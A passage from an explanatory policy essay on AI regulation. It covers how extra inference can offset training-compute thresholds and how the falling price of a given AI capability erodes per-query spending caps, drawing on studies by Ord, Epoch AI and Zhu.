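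The line is much less clear if users can make up for less training with more inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, it takes about 25 times as much inference to offset a tenfold cut in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one, so it would need about 25 times the usual inference to match a model at the first and about 630 times to match one at the second. If a task normally costs 10 cents, that is $2.50 and $63, and a $100 cap per query would allow both. The rule is rough, and on some hard tasks a smaller model may never catch up. But even if the rule underestimated the inference needed by a factor of ten, matching a model at the EU threshold would cost $25, which an ordinary user could still afford.

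Ord expected the problem to begin with a few important tasks, because someone could multiply the inference on them by 100,000 long before anyone had enough chips to do it for every user. The problem was already becoming more general in 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, which used o3, might outperform a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while technically remaining below that threshold.

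One remedy would be to add inference to the total. But before releasing a model, a developer knows how much computation went into training and can't know how much each customer will later use. Ord points out that the present thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas the new one would depend on how people use them. In principle, a per-query cap could supply a figure for inference by limiting how much computation any one query can use, but only if users can't get further by combining queries.

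Ord's other suggestion is a threshold that still applies to models. It would cover every model above 10²⁶ operations, plus those above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to make good use of extra inference. This would be more complicated and leave more room for argument. Since leading developers now train nearly all their models to reason at length, it would probably amount to lowering the threshold to 10²⁴.

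### The falling price of a given ability

Even a well-chosen dollar figure goes out of date, because the same result gets cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% (0.53⁴) of what it was.

For each score on a benchmark, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting both the price per token and the number of tokens the model used. The Portuguese technology site Pplware lists the five benchmarks in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Two test mathematics: a mock version of the AIME (an American school competition) and the first three levels of FrontierMath. GPQA Diamond covers the sciences, and the other two are sets of game puzzles, one of them in chess.

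*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example of falling prices. A model from OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond after adjusting for guessing (81.25% of answers correct) for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. At the average rate of decline, the price would have fallen by a factor of about 47 over 18 months.

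If one $100 limit applied to every model on the market, then after a year $100 would buy what had cost about $1,300, and after two years what had cost about $16,900. The limit would look the same and allow far more. If a result costs X dollars today and prices fall by a factor of g each year, the time until it fits under a cap of C dollars is:

t = ln(X / C) / ln g

Other estimates of g are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The table compares the bottom of that range with Epoch's average, for a $100 cap.

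| Result | Cost today | Fits under the cap if prices fall 5 times a year | If they fall 13 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical takeover of Zero Energy | $168 | After 4 months | After 2½ months |
| Attack on HAWK | $100,000 | After 4.3 years | After 2.7 years |
| Brown's example of a state's budget for one task | $10 million | After 7.2 years | After 4.5 years |

The averages may understate how fast prices fall for the abilities that worry safety testers most, which are usually new. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a performance level falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. If the rate slowed steadily between those two figures, a level that cost about $3,700 when first reached would cost $100 a year later, and one that cost about $35,000 would cost $100 after two years. Prices may fall faster at first because the first company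 to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but the study did not test this explanation.

There are also reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly. The quarterly fall varied by subject, from 39% on game puzzles to 52% in mathematics. None of the five benchmarks tested hacking, and the only biology was in GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, which would lower the price of reaching a given score without making useful work cheaper. Epoch's method also measures prices for a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. As Pplware notes, real users don't, so they save less. But an attacker planning a $100,000 project has good reason to look for the cheapest model, so Epoch's method suits this question better than an average customer's bill would. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling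 Cost of Intelligence*, an earlier talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gave an even wider range for the annual fall, from 9-fold to 900-fold.

### A cap on one model and a rule for all of them

The price of a given level of ability falls mainly because new models replace old ones, which does not affect a cap on a single model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to separate price changes on existing models from the effect of new ones. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, while the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year (uncertainty range 10% to 59%). All of the 40% decline came from more capable models entering the market, and the average list price of the models on sale rose.

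Zhu's 40% fall is much slower than Epoch's thirteenfold fall, but the two studies measured different things. Zhu measured the price per token across the whole market, so a model that solves a problem with a tenth of the tokens counts as no cheaper. Zhu's data did not establish any decline in the price of completed tasks after adjusting for quality. But they covered only 14 of the 87 models that mattered most for Epoch's result, so they can't show that Epoch is wrong.

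A developer that caps spending at $100 per query and never changes its model can therefore rely on its test for quite a while. After a year, $100 would buy about 7% more tokens. If scores rise 7 points with each tenfold increase in spending, that would add about a fifth of a point. The broad fall in the price of intelligence would not by itself invalidate the test, but a sharp price cut or a better scaffold could raise the score further, so the developer would still need to watch for both.

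If a regulator sets one $100 limit for every model, the limit also covers models that nobody had tested when the regulator chose the figure. Testing each new model at $100 before release would preserve the argument for a cap, but more and more models would fail the test. The developer of a failing model would have to lower the cap, add other safeguards or hold the model back.

Testing above the cap can give some advance warning. If prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, what a model can do today for $1,300 is a rough guide to what some model will do for $100 next year. Looking two years ahead would cost $16,900 per attempt. Such tests will miss anything that today's model can't do at any price, which made up most of the progress AISI measured between generations.

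The regulator could also lower the limit on a schedule. At Epoch's average rate of price decline, a $100 cap would have to fall to $7.70 after one year and 59 cents after two to hold users to the same level of performance. But prices don't fall that smoothly. Zhu found that half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano came onto the market, and that there was no clear decline from January to July 2026. A scheduled limit would have been too loose just after each drop and too strict in the months when prices didn't change, so a regulator would do better to review the figure whenever a markedly better or cheaper model appears.
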